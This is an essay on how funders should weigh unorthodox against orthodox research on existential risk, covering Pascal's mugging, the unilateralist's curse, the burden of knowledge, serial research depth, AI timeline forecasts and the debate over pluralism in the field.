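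Existential risk projects often study different threats but share the aim of keeping humanity alive, as work on engineered pandemics and nuclear war does. The asymmetry between ignoring a good idea and backing a bad one is therefore a better argument for moving money from ordinary research to existential risk than for moving it from orthodox to heterodox work within the field. A warning about a threat that nobody studies may still deserve priority, but only because the first work on it could reduce the total risk by more, since extinction from an unfamiliar cause would be no worse than extinction from a familiar one.

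The case for cold fusion has the same difficulty. Price bases much of it on the world's urgent need for clean energy, but that need is equally a reason to fund solar power, batteries or conventional fusion. The Google team compared its work with ITER, an international fusion project that has attracted $25 billion. Google's $10 million, 0.04% of that sum, would have made little difference to ITER, but it paid for a careful re-examination of cold fusion. If the grant was a good choice, it was mainly because so few reputable laboratories were already doing the work.

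### Too many ideas pass

A threshold of 0.1% also lets in far more ideas than anyone can fund. If 2,000 proposals pass and the foundation has money for 20, it still needs another way to choose among them.

Such small probabilities are also very hard to estimate. An expert who calls an idea "almost certainly wrong" could mean it has a 0.1% chance of being right, or a 0.01% chance. With the same costs and benefits, an idea with a 0.01% chance has an expected gain of only 0.1 units against a cost of 1. A funder that assumes every unlikely idea has a 0.1% chance could spend its whole budget on ideas like this.

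The extreme version of this problem is *Pascal's mugging*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky named in 2007. A stranger asks for $10 and promises to use magic to save a trillion trillion lives in return. He is almost certainly lying, but if there is even a one-in-a-trillion chance that he isn't, the expected value of paying him is a trillion lives. If the victim is more sceptical, the stranger can promise to save more people, so anyone who follows the calculation can be robbed this way.

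One reply is that a claim should become less believable as the promised reward grows, since very few people could ever be in a position to save a trillion trillion lives. If the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, the stranger gains nothing by exaggerating. Another reply is to ignore any probability below some minimum. But any minimum is arbitrary, and someone who ignores a thousand separate dangers because each falls just below it may be ignoring a large danger overall. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution.

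Price, by contrast, wants a funder to act on a chance of about one in twenty, and he cites expert opinion to support that figure. In 2004 the US Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers about the evidence for low-energy nuclear reactions. One was completely convinced, and a third of them were at least somewhat convinced. A proposal is closer to a mugging when its advocates have little to say about why the idea might work and rely instead on the number of future people it would save if it did.

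Price isn't sure whether science could escape harmful reputation traps without "opening the floodgates" to every strange idea. Part of the answer may be that he mostly asks for attention, which takes less time and money than a research programme. If an expert can find the fatal flaw in most bad ideas within a week, the threshold for spending a week on an idea can be much lower than the threshold for a five-year grant.

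### When research can do harm

In the examples so far, a mistaken project wastes only its budget. Suppose the earlier grant, with its 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, also has a 1% chance of causing 50,000. The expected harm of 500 deaths cancels the expected benefit, so the grant's expected value is zero.

A reader of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* commented that a funder could accidentally make a catastrophe more likely, for example by paying for a dangerous virology experiment or intensifying competition between AI companies.

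Counting such harms as part of *C* can raise the threshold a lot. If the average loss from pursuing a mistaken idea is 100 units instead of 1, and success is still worth 1,000, the idea needs a 9% chance of being sound.

Research can also do harm when it is right. Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example, but a general idea, or just the knowledge that something is possible, may be enough for a skilled person to cause harm. Discussing public facts can also be dangerous, because someone who wants to do damage has many methods to choose from, and a report on society's worst vulnerabilities narrows the search.

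Bostrom accepts that studying existential risk could do more harm than good, though he likes to think that it usually reduces the risk. Even when such research is very likely to be correct, a funder has to consider who else could use the results before awarding a grant.

### The most optimistic person decides

In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, but it took only one, and rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

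In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this case to illustrate the *unilateralist's curse*. The curse arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether it would do good. The action then goes ahead if even one of them overestimates its value enough.

Suppose the true value of an action is −1, so that it would do harm, and each person's estimate is unbiased but contains a random error with a standard deviation of 1. Everyone means well and acts only if their own estimate is positive. Someone deciding alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead rises to 58% with five people and 82% with ten, because the highest estimate alone determines whether anyone acts.

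Foundations are in this position when a project needs just one of them to say yes. Suppose one foundation values a project at 1.5. As before, its error has a standard deviation of 1, and the true values of projects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. After correcting for the likely error, the foundation should expect a value of 0.75 and make the grant. Then it learns that four equally careful foundations each valued the project at −0.5. The combined estimate, corrected in the same way, is about −0.08, so it should refuse. Funders should therefore be more suspicious of a project that many careful funders have turned down, especially if it could do serious harm.

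How much weight a funder should give other funders' refusals depends on why they refused. They may have run out of money, or thought the project harmless but dull. If they all consulted the same hostile reviewer, five refusals are little more informative than one. A reputation trap could also lead many funders to refuse without looking at the evidence. A funder should therefore ask the others for their reasons, and give an unexplained refusal less weight than a specific warning.

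Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to counter the unilateralist's curse. People can share their information, hold a vote and accept the result, or demand a larger expected benefit before acting alone. In one version of their model, where actions are as likely to be good as bad, each person should act only if they estimate the action's value to be above 0.54 in a group of two, or above 1 in a group of four.

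One of their slogans is "comply in action, defy in thought". A scientist who loses the vote can still think the majority is wrong and try to persuade it. So the remedy allows a wide range of theories, except where publishing a theory is itself the dangerous action.

The same problem works in reverse when any one person can block a project. The person with the most pessimistic estimate then decides whether it goes ahead, so too many good projects are blocked. A foundation that funds only what every reviewer supports will have this problem.

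### The costs of caution

Bostrom and colleagues concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the secret Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would probably have objected. But they suspect people remember such cases because the successes were more dramatic than the failures, even if the failures were more common.

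They also suggest that modern science may have little bias against acting alone, because it rewards originality. This seems to conflict with Stanford's view that grant panels make scientists conservative, but both could be right. A scientist who needs a panel's approval may be too cautious to explore strange theories, yet too quick to publish a dangerous result because the first to publish gets the credit.

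Orthodox work can do harm too. The same paper describes a hypothetical case in which scientists pursuing a conventional goal, an HIV vaccine, accidentally create a form of the virus that spreads through the air. In AI safety, some researchers worry that solving easily recognised problems will speed up the deployment of dangerous systems. A foundation that checks only its heterodox grants for possible harm will miss cases like these.

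People also tend to notice the harm a project does more than the good a rejected one would have done. Critics can blame a foundation if its grant leads to an accident, but not for a remedy that was never discovered. Currie adds that scientists who point out dangers in their own field already take a professional risk, so a strong expectation that they defer to colleagues could silence important warnings. But warnings can also do harm. Currie notes that a technology that starts to seem illegitimate can quickly lose researchers and funding, which is a loss if the technology was safe and useful.

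The asymmetry is a good reason to fund a novel project when it is cheap and easy to stop, its results would be hard to misuse, and the money would otherwise go to something with much less at stake. It becomes a reason for caution when the project could cause irreversible harm to people who never agreed to it. One idea can lead to both kinds of project. Some scientists have proposed cooling the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the atmosphere. A computer study of the effects on rainfall would cost little, and if the idea is bad, the study might help to show that. Spraying the particles would affect the whole world, and perhaps twenty countries might one day each be able to do it alone. The enormous stakes are a reason to pay for the study, but also a reason for no country to start spraying just because its own scientists are optimistic.

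## What depth provides, and how deadlines change the choice

Researchers who pursue a new idea give up whatever they would have achieved by continuing their existing work. An established programme has shared methods, trained people and colleagues who can spot mistakes, and a new one may need years to acquire them.

### How results build on each other

Suppose three groups study famine after a nuclear war. One estimates the loss of grain, a second the loss of fish, and a third how much food countries would still trade. If all three assume the same amount of smoke in the atmosphere, someone can combine their results to estimate how many people would starve. If each assumes a different amount, someone has to redo two of the studies first. The shared assumption is useful even if it is somewhat wrong, because all three groups can rerun their models when there is a better estimate.

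People who share methods can also check each other's work. Someone who has never used a crop model can tell whether a paper about one is clear, but only an experienced modeller is likely to notice that a predicted harvest is too large for the available sunlight. The medical school evaluators who gave lower scores to proposals near their own expertise may have been noticing such flaws. These checks are especially valuable in existential risk research, where nobody can wait for the catastrophe to see whether a forecast was right. They catch mistakes in applying a method better than mistakes in the method itself, since experts who all learned the same false assumption are unlikely to question it.

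Keeping up with colleagues takes time, though. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, modelled this with researchers who each have a numbered level of knowledge. Whenever a researcher acts, they either innovate, which raises their own level by one, or copy the level of a colleague who knows more. In one version everybody can see who is ahead, so the leaders innovate and the rest catch up. A community of *N* researchers then advances at a speed of about

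√(2*N*/π),

measured in levels gained in the time it takes each researcher to act once on average. That is about 8 levels for 100 researchers and 80 for 10,000. A hundred times as many people make only ten times as much progress, because most of them spend most of their time catching up.

In another version, researchers can't see who is ahead and must decide in advance how to divide their time. By the paper's formulas, two researchers progress fastest if they spend about 95% of their time innovating, while in an extremely large community the best share is about 72%.

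If the first version is roughly right, splitting a community slows progress less than one might expect. Two programmes of 50 people would each advance at about 70% of the speed of one programme of 100. But the model has no minimum team size. It also treats every innovation as progress in the same direction, so it can't represent a programme that is advancing rapidly in the wrong one.

### The burden of knowledge

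The economist Benjamin Jones (2008) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* that as knowledge accumulates, innovators have more to learn before they can contribute. He calls this the *burden of knowledge*. Innovators can respond by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for original work, or by learning a narrower subject, which means they need collaborators.

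Jones gives the invention of the microprocessor as an example. Ted Hoff had the original idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn their design into a working chip. According to the history Jones quotes, the engineer Federico Faggin was probably the only person in the world who did. Skill like this is often *tacit*, which means people acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. A funder can pay for a new programme's salaries and equipment straight away, but if nobody has the relevant skill yet, its researchers will need time to develop it. The programme may also need several specialists before it can produce anything, as in the earlier example of an approach that was useless with fewer than five people.

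To test his account, Jones used records of 2.9 million US patents and found the ages of about 55,000 inventors. Between 1975 and 1999, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Among inventors whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about eight months per decade. Inventors who worked alone also became less likely to switch technologies between patents.

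Jones then compared technologies, using the number of earlier patents behind each invention to measure how much knowledge it required. Deeper fields had larger teams and more specialized inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices averaged 1.41. But inventors in nearly every field were about 29 at their first patent. In Jones's model, this is because people spread across fields until each offers the same expected income, so nobody has a reason to train longer in one field than in another. Inventors in a deep field instead learn a smaller part of it.

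The ages come from a public website that had matches for only some inventors, and Jones warns that these weren't a random sample. Newer data on scientific papers partly fit his account. In *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) studied about 48,000 articles from six fields. They estimate that research teams grew by 37% between 2010 and 2022, while the range of topics within a paper narrowed slightly. However, they found no clear narrowing in the range of topics established researchers work on.

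They also compared the citations of 959 papers with the publication history of one contributor to each paper. Contributors with more previous work in the paper's subfield tended to have higher citation scores, by about 8% (plausibly between 2% and 15%) for a typical difference in depth. Contributors who had worked on a wider range of topics had no clear advantage. Specialists may do better work, or they may have more colleagues who know and cite them.

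The burden of knowledge varies a lot within existential risk research. A newcomer can catch up with the debate over how to define an existential risk far more quickly than with virology. An outsider with an unorthodox view is therefore more likely to contribute alone to that debate than to the design of a new pandemic defence.

### When researchers change fields

A 2025 study in *Nature* by Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Jones and others found that newcomers write fewer highly cited papers, an effect they call the *pivot penalty*. They analysed 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*.

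Hill and colleagues measured how far a paper departed from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals cited in each. A distance of 0 means that the author cited the same mix of journals as before, and 1 means that the paper and the earlier work had no cited journals in common. Papers closest to their author's earlier work were more than three times as likely to be among the most-cited 5% as those farthest from it. This gap appeared across fields and career stages, and it grew over the decades.

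Most of the penalty for changing fields probably reflects weaker work. Patents that took inventors far from their earlier work also had less impact in the market, where academic loyalties matter little. Hill and colleagues also found a penalty when outside events, such as the Covid-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new areas, which suggests that the penalty doesn't arise only because people change fields when their old research is going badly.

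The way research is received may still explain part of the pivot penalty. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous referee suggested that changes in what journals prefer could contribute, as could the timing of rewards, which tend to come late for novel work. The referee also questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field, and thought the study had given too little attention to the benefits of changing direction.

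*Nature*'s editors responded that science should encourage and reward researchers who explore new fields. Better rewards would reduce the damage to their careers, but the researchers would still have to learn the new subject. The study compares single papers, so it doesn't show that people who change fields remain at a disadvantage ten years later. A foundation that recruits established scientists to a new programme should expect their early papers to be weaker than their usual work, and shouldn't cancel the programme for that reason alone.

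### Depth in a mistaken programme

A group can share methods, train students and check its calculations for decades, and still achieve little because its basic assumption is false. Its depth may then be mostly wasted. But people also discover false assumptions through deep knowledge, as astronomers did when they studied the orbit of Mercury.

In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by predicting an unseen planet, and astronomers found Neptune close to where he said it would be. In 1859 he reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicted. Later measurements put the difference at 43 arcseconds per century, or roughly one-eightieth of a degree. Nobody could have noticed this without calculating the pull of the other planets on Mercury very precisely.

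Le Verrier again suggested unseen matter, probably a planet close to the Sun. Astronomers named the planet Vulcan and spent decades looking for it, but it doesn't exist. Einstein explained the discrepancy in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

Astronomers found the problem because they had mastered the established theory, as Kuhn would have expected, but the theory also led them to the wrong solution. The search for Vulcan was mostly wasted, but the measurements of Mercury's orbit became some of the first evidence for Einstein's theory. Similarly, the researchers who failed to find cold fusion produced better instruments for measuring heat. Work in a mistaken programme is more likely to remain useful if it produces data or tools that people with different assumptions can use, rather than elaborate theories built on the mistaken assumption.

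This gives a funder who is unsure about a programme a reason to pay for its measurements before its more speculative theories, and to keep some people who know the programme well but don't depend on it for their jobs. An expert whose career rests on Newtonian gravity may find an anomaly, but has a strong incentive to explain it with another unseen planet like Vulcan instead of questioning the theory.

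### Work that extra people can't speed up

Some research has to happen in a fixed order, a property Toby Ord calls *serial depth* in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He compares it to building a skyscraper, where workers must finish the structure of one storey before they start the next. A funder can't make up for a late start by hiring more people, because most of them would have nothing to do until the earlier steps were complete.

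Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute illustrates the problem with an example. Suppose making advanced AI safe requires 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 consist of five-year projects that can all run at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four projects that each take 25 years, because every step depends on the one before. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, there is just enough time. If it is 24 years away, the four long projects won't be finished in time, even if thousands more people join.

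Soares thinks theoretical work is especially likely to be serial. In his reading of the history of science, one generation often builds a field around slightly wrong concepts, and the next learns the field well enough to see what is wrong with those concepts and replace them. He expects work closer to observing how existing AI systems behave to be easier to divide among many people.

If he is right, a community that wants the results of a long theoretical programme has to start it early and keep it going. This supports depth, but not orthodox work in particular, since an unorthodox programme may also need 25 years. If only ten years remain, a 25-year programme of either kind won't finish.

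Ord is less sure that serial depth matters this much. He calls it the factor he is least certain of, and the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Soares's 25 years is also an assumption, because nobody can say how many steps a solution requires until someone has found it.

AI systems might reduce the delay by working faster than people. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues for trying extremely hard to automate alignment research, because making superintelligent AI safe could take an enormous amount of it in a short time. But adding copies of an AI researcher has the same limitation as adding human researchers, because some steps can't start until others are finished. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* warns that limits on how much research can happen in parallel could slow or prevent a technological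 explosion even after AI systems take over research. It also notes that AI could speed up research in other ways, for example if each copy became better at choosing what to work on. A million copies could run a million independent experiments at once, but they would speed up a sequence of 25 dependent steps only if they made each step quicker or found a way to skip some.

### When a trial is worth a year

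A deadline also affects the choice between methods even when no step takes long. Suppose a researcher's familiar method produces 0.5 units of progress a year. A new method has a 20% chance of producing 1 unit a year and otherwise produces nothing, and it takes a year to find out which.

If the researcher tries the new method, expected progress in the first year is 0.2 units, compared with 0.5 for the familiar one. In each later year the researcher uses whichever method turned out better. That means a 20% chance of 1 unit and an 80% chance of 0.5, for an average of 0.6. The trial therefore loses 0.3 units in the first year and gains 0.1 in each later year, so it breaks even after four years.

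| Years left | Familiar method yields 0.5: stay | Try the new one first | Familiar method yields 0.1: stay | Try the new one first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 2.72 |

The researcher should try the new method if ten years remain, but stay with the familiar one if only three do. But if the familiar method produces only 0.1 units a year, trying the new one is better even with one year left, because the researcher gives up so little output by switching.

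People who expect a disaster soon can therefore reach opposite conclusions about unorthodox research. Those who think existing methods are working will want to use the remaining time on them, while those who think these methods are nearly useless will want to try something else, however close the deadline is.

The disagreement is even sharper if partial progress is worthless. Suppose there are three years left and preventing the disaster takes 2 units of progress. The familiar method will produce 1.5, so it is certain to fail, while the new one has a 20% chance of succeeding. If 1.5 units are enough, the familiar method is certain to succeed, and trying the new one first would cut the chance of success to 20%, because a failed trial leaves time for only 1 unit of familiar work. A short deadline therefore favours orthodox work only for people who think such work might be enough.

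Real trials are rarely so quick or clear. If it takes three years to learn whether the new method works, the break-even point rises from four years to twelve. Small early tests are therefore more useful when time is short, even if they can rule out only the worst ideas. A community can also have a few people run the trial while the others continue as before, but it must then decide how many to move, as in the example of the ten researchers.

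### When nobody knows the deadline

AI forecasts differ widely on how much time remains. Ord's *Broad Timelines* (2026) reviews several. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the average forecast of the time until artificial general intelligence fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. These forecasts differ partly because they concern different events.

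Individual forecasters are also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a well-known proponent of short timelines, has a median of 2030 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gives a 10% chance that it will arrive after about 2050. Ord's median is 2038 for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he said transformative AI was likely a decade away.

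A researcher can decide without settling on one of these dates. In the example where the familiar method yields 0.5 units, each extra year adds the same amount to the value of a trial, so the decision depends on the average number of years left. If three and ten years are equally likely, the average is 6.5, and the trial is worthwhile. Kokotajlo's median is fairly early, but his forecast also leaves an average of more than four years because it includes a chance that AI takes much longer. The one-year trial is therefore still worthwhile for a researcher in this position, though a three-year trial would be much harder to justify.

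The average can mislead if work done before an early deadline is worth more than work done before a late one. If AI arrives in 2028 rather than 2045, far fewer people will have worked on the problem, so each of them may make a bigger difference. According to Wiblin, who conducted the July interview, Ord agrees that work aimed at short timelines is more neglected and more concrete. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that governments and academics should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk are strongly hedged against one, and may even be betting on it.

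Ord worries that this group underrates projects that take five years or more, such as founding a research field or training students. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A project that needs five years to produce results would therefore lose about a fifth of its expected value because it might finish too late. That loss is small if the project is several times better than the alternatives.

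Ord's 2014 paper gives a different reason to delay some kinds of work. People are bad at predicting distant threats, so someone who spends a decade on one way of making AI safe may learn that it addressed the wrong risk, or that the AI industry would have done it anyway. Ord thought specific research done then might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. He thought it better to start with work that would improve later efforts, such as finding the right direction, developing skills and attracting more people. Trying different approaches to see which deserve more support belongs in this early phase, and sustained work on the best ones mostly comes later. He made an exception for research with so many steps that it had to start early.

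In 2014 Ord cited a survey in which experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, 26 years away. His own median forecast, made in 2026, is almost the same date, now only 12 years away. By his earlier reasoning, the community should now spend more of its effort on specific problems and less on preparation. The wide range of forecasts is still a reason to keep doing some preparation, because it would have plenty of time to help if AI arrived late.

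Other existential risks don't have an expected arrival date. If the chance of a nuclear war were 1% a year, the average wait would be about 100 years, though the war could still begin tomorrow. Researchers could spend a year testing a new way to prevent it without giving up much, and the test could improve decades of later work. They therefore have less reason than AI researchers to reject an idea because it might take too long to test.

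## The argument over pluralism in existential risk studies

Existential risk researchers disagree about whether their field needs more variety, and those who want more don't always want the same kind. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2019), Currie made a philosophical case for variety. He argues that the subject needs wide searches, which try ideas far from what researchers expect to work, but that science mostly rewards narrow ones. In 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp accused the field of relying on a single worldview, and in 2023 a group of researchers published a joint statement in favour of pluralism.

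### Why the subject might need wide searches

Currie starts from the lack of precedents for some existential risks. Scientists usually learn about a kind of event by comparing many examples of it. Asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions leave traces in rock, and humans have survived such hazards for about 100,000 years, which is some reason to expect that humans will survive them for the next hundred years. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have no comparable record.

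The systems involved are also hard to isolate. If an extreme solar flare knocked out every satellite, an engineer could work out which services would fail first. But the failures would disrupt trade, transport, hospitals and governments at the same time, and each of these depends on the others. Researchers therefore can't study the parts separately and add up the results, as a laboratory biologist often can with fruit flies.

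Researchers don't know which risks are missing from their list of threats. This is a different kind of uncertainty from not knowing how likely a nuclear war is.

Finally, extinction attracts public attention, so governments might overreact to an early, mistaken warning, or stop listening after several warnings seem to come to nothing. Currie also cites the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, who thinks people neglect very rare disasters because they are hard to imagine, and because concern can fall as the number of victims rises. The threat of legal penalties also does little to help, since courts might not survive the disaster.

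Some of these features support wide searches better than others. An incomplete list of threats is a direct reason to look for unfamiliar ones. The lack of precedents and the interconnected systems are reasons to combine several methods, since no single one is reliable. Public attention is, if anything, a reason for caution, because a field that tries many strange ideas will also raise more false alarms. Currie concludes from this attention only that researchers must communicate carefully.

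Currie supports the rest of the argument by comparing existential risk research with two other sciences that work with poor evidence, conservation biology and palaeontology. Michael Soulé described conservation biology in 1985 as a *crisis discipline*, a field in which anyone who can help works on an urgent problem, and researchers often have to give advice before they are sure of the theory. In Currie's account, palaeontologists succeed because they speculate freely, adapt their tools to each case and use whatever evidence they can get.

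Palaeontologists work in universities, compete for grants and submit their papers to peer review. If they are as creative as Currie says, the pressures that Stanford blames for scientific conservatism don't always stop scientists from exploring a wide range of ideas. But a new fossil can rule out a wild idea in palaeontology. Existential risk researchers rarely get such evidence, so if they speculate as freely, they may end up with far more ideas than they can test.

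### Rewards that fit the problem

Currie calls a field *well adapted* when its incentives encourage the kind of research its problem requires. He contrasts this with Kitcher's notion of a *well-ordered* science, which chooses its questions by weighing what informed people want to know against the cost and likely success of finding out. A well-ordered field can still be poorly adapted if its incentives favor unsuitable methods for answering the questions it has chosen.

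Suppose a funder pays for research on famine after a huge volcanic eruption. The agronomists it hires want permanent jobs, so they need papers in leading agronomy journals, which prefer work on the field's core questions. Each agronomist therefore studies one crop in detail, and nobody works out how export bans and panic buying would affect who gets the food. The agronomists are responding well to their incentives, but those incentives leave part of the problem unstudied.

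Currie thinks the divisions between disciplines are a serious obstacle, because interdisciplinary papers tend to appear in less prestigious journals, which makes them risky for young scientists. He cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature*, which reported that three-quarters of more than 5,000 early-career researchers intended to pursue careers in science, although only three or four in a hundred British PhD students would get a permanent university post.

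He doesn't recommend particular reforms. Any change in incentives would be an experiment on people's livelihoods, so he wants trials to include safety nets for the scientists involved. He also doesn't want all of science to change, since narrow searches may be best in most fields. He doubts that there is a simple trade-off between creativity and productivity, though he thinks communities often have to decide which to favour.

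### Creative or just chaotic?

Currie measures a community's creativity by how likely its members are to explore a wide range of solutions. He admits that this measure doesn't distinguish a creative search from a chaotic one. A virologist who borrows an idea from ecology and someone who picks causes of extinction at random may both arrive at ideas far from existing work, but only the virologist has a reason to expect those ideas to be useful.

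Schneider (2020), in *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, challenges Currie's account with remarks by the physicist Carlo Rovelli. In 2018 Rovelli complained that theoretical physicists, partly influenced by Kuhn's picture of scientific revolutions, had come to treat almost any untested idea as worth pursuing. He thought this had produced much useless theory, and that successful physicists had usually built on what earlier theories got right. Schneider concludes that nobody yet understands very well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science.

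Theoretical physicists also face grant panels and a crowded job market, so if they speculate too often, those pressures don't always make scientists cautious. Currie could reply that a whole field can converge on one speculative idea. When hundreds of physicists work on variations of an untested theory, the theory may be far from any evidence, but each new paper is close to what their colleagues expect, so by Currie's measure they are searching narrowly.

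The charge that leaps waste effort is harder to answer. Physics has two very well-tested theories, general relativity and quantum mechanics, and an idea that ignores them is probably wrong. Nobody knows anything nearly as reliable about how civilisations end, so researchers have less reason to stay close to existing ideas. But some parts of existential risk research rest on firm knowledge, such as how smoke blocks sunlight, and an unorthodox idea that contradicts that knowledge deserves little funding. Currie's argument is therefore more convincing about which threats to consider, and how disasters might combine, than about the physics or biology of each threat.

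### The techno-utopian approach

Currie worries about incentives that affect science in general, while Cremer and Kemp blame the ideas on which the field was built. In *Democratising Risk*, first released in 2021, they argue that the field grew up around a *techno-utopian approach* that combines three beliefs. *Transhumanism* is the view that it is valuable to explore forms of life beyond the human, such as minds that run on computers or people with vastly longer lives. *Total utilitarianism* holds that people should produce as much total well-being as possible, so adding happy people makes the world better. *Strong longtermism* holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever has the best effects on the far future. For someone who accepts all three, the worst thing about extinction is the loss of an enormous, technologically advanced future.

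Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that not every author in this tradition accepts all of it. As evidence of its dominance, they report that by May 2021 two of Bostrom's papers had a combined 1,046 citations, while a 2018 paper that proposed a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and Bostrom's papers were much older. His papers received about 39 citations each per year and the newer one about 8, a ratio of about five to one, compared with forty-four to one for total citations. Many researchers also cite a definition without accepting the philosophy behind it.

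One of their complaints is about whose values count. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and they suspect that very few people worldwide share the whole techno-utopian vision. They don't claim that this makes the vision false, but they think people who advise governments on the future of humanity shouldn't rely on one unusual outlook when nobody knows which outlook is right.

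Cremer and Kemp also think that apparently neutral definitions hide these values. Toby Ord's definition refers to humanity's potential without specifying what that potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding. Cremer and Kemp reply that people can't tell which risks to remove until they have decided what they want to protect. They accept that the problem is much smaller for extinction itself, because almost everyone wants to avoid it.

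They also object, like other critics, to assessing hazards one at a time, and would rather ask how much each adds to the overall chance of extinction. For example, spraying particles into the atmosphere to cool the planet may not look like a catastrophic threat by itself. But if a nuclear war stopped the spraying for long enough, the warming it had masked would return quickly, just when the survivors were least able to cope. Someone who studies nuclear war and geoengineering separately could miss this.

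Cremer and Kemp also believe the approach leads to dangerous advice. Its leading authors tend to treat technological progress as unstoppable, so they recommend developing protective technologies first and say little about banning harmful ones. As a counterexample, Cremer and Kemp cite a 1976 treaty against the military use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research on it. They also object to Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against weapons of mass destruction that anyone could make. Under this system, everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would use the threat of extinction to justify such powers and then keep them. In a study they cite, more people died in natural disasters when governments used more emergency powers, even after the researchers adjusted for the severity of the disasters.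 However, a government may also use more powers because its response is already failing.

Cremer and Kemp recommend that researchers separate the science of catastrophe from the ethics of extinction and of good futures, state their assumptions openly, and adopt methods from climate science and disaster research. Above all, they want a more varied field, and they want ordinary citizens to debate and approve its policy proposals. They support this partly with work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who modelled how a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. But in Hong and Page's model, the problem-solvers all agree on which of two answers is better once they see both, while people who disagree about what humanity's future should be often won't agree on that.

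Cremer and Kemp's pluralism also differs from Currie's. Currie wants researchers to speculate more freely about unfamiliar threats. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field already puts speculative threats, such as AI, ahead of better-documented ones, such as climate change. They suggest a plausibility test that would keep attention and money away from very improbable dangers. So although they want a wider range of people and methods, they would narrow the search for risks in this respect. They also say that the field must "converge on a trustworthy methodology", which seems to conflict with their call for a diversity of frameworks, unless they mean only common standards for stating assumptions.

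### Statements in favour of pluralism

In May 2023 the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held a four-day workshop on pluralism in the field. Eighteen attendees later signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies*, whose principal author was Gideon Futerman of Oxford. The signatories included Anders Sandberg, a senior researcher at FHI, which Bostrom directed, so they were not all outsiders. Signatories didn't have to endorse every point.

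Besides pointing to the sparse evidence, they gave a political reason for pluralism. Reducing a risk usually requires a coalition, and people who worry about different threats may find that those threats have the same political causes. Their ethical reason was that none of them was certain which moral theory is right. They wanted more work from neglected disciplines such as political science, anthropology and archaeology, and more involvement from people outside the United States and northern Europe. They also wanted the power to support different approaches spread across the community, because they thought no single person could represent enough points of view.

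The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a separate statement on ethical views. Its main example is a paper by GCRI researcher Andrea Owe, who argues that humanity should eventually spread thriving ecosystems across the cosmos. Owe defends *ecocentrism*, the view that the ultimate goal is the flourishing of ecosystems rather than the welfare of individuals. GCRI knew of only one earlier study of global catastrophic risk that embraced this view.

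Owe's ultimate goal is unusual, but her near-term goal is the same as everyone else's in the field, to avoid a global catastrophe. Like many of the utilitarians whom Cremer and Kemp criticise, she also assumes that distant places and times matter as much as near ones and that people should do as much good as possible. GCRI's leaders have written papers with her that take no position on whether ecosystems or welfare matter more. If researchers with different values can work together this easily, greater variety in those values may win the field more allies without changing much of its research. GCRI does reject ethical views that favour a global catastrophe, though it thinks researchers can learn from considering them.

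A further statement on the field's goals and values followed in March 2024. According to CSER (2024), its researchers and collaborators signed the statement, which emphasises how one catastrophe can leave people less able to deal with other problems.

### Objections on the Effective Altruism Forum

Futerman posted the 2023 *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers were unimpressed. In a highly rated comment, a user called quinn objected that the statement praised pluralism without naming any neglected ideas that deserved another look, or any that should stay neglected.

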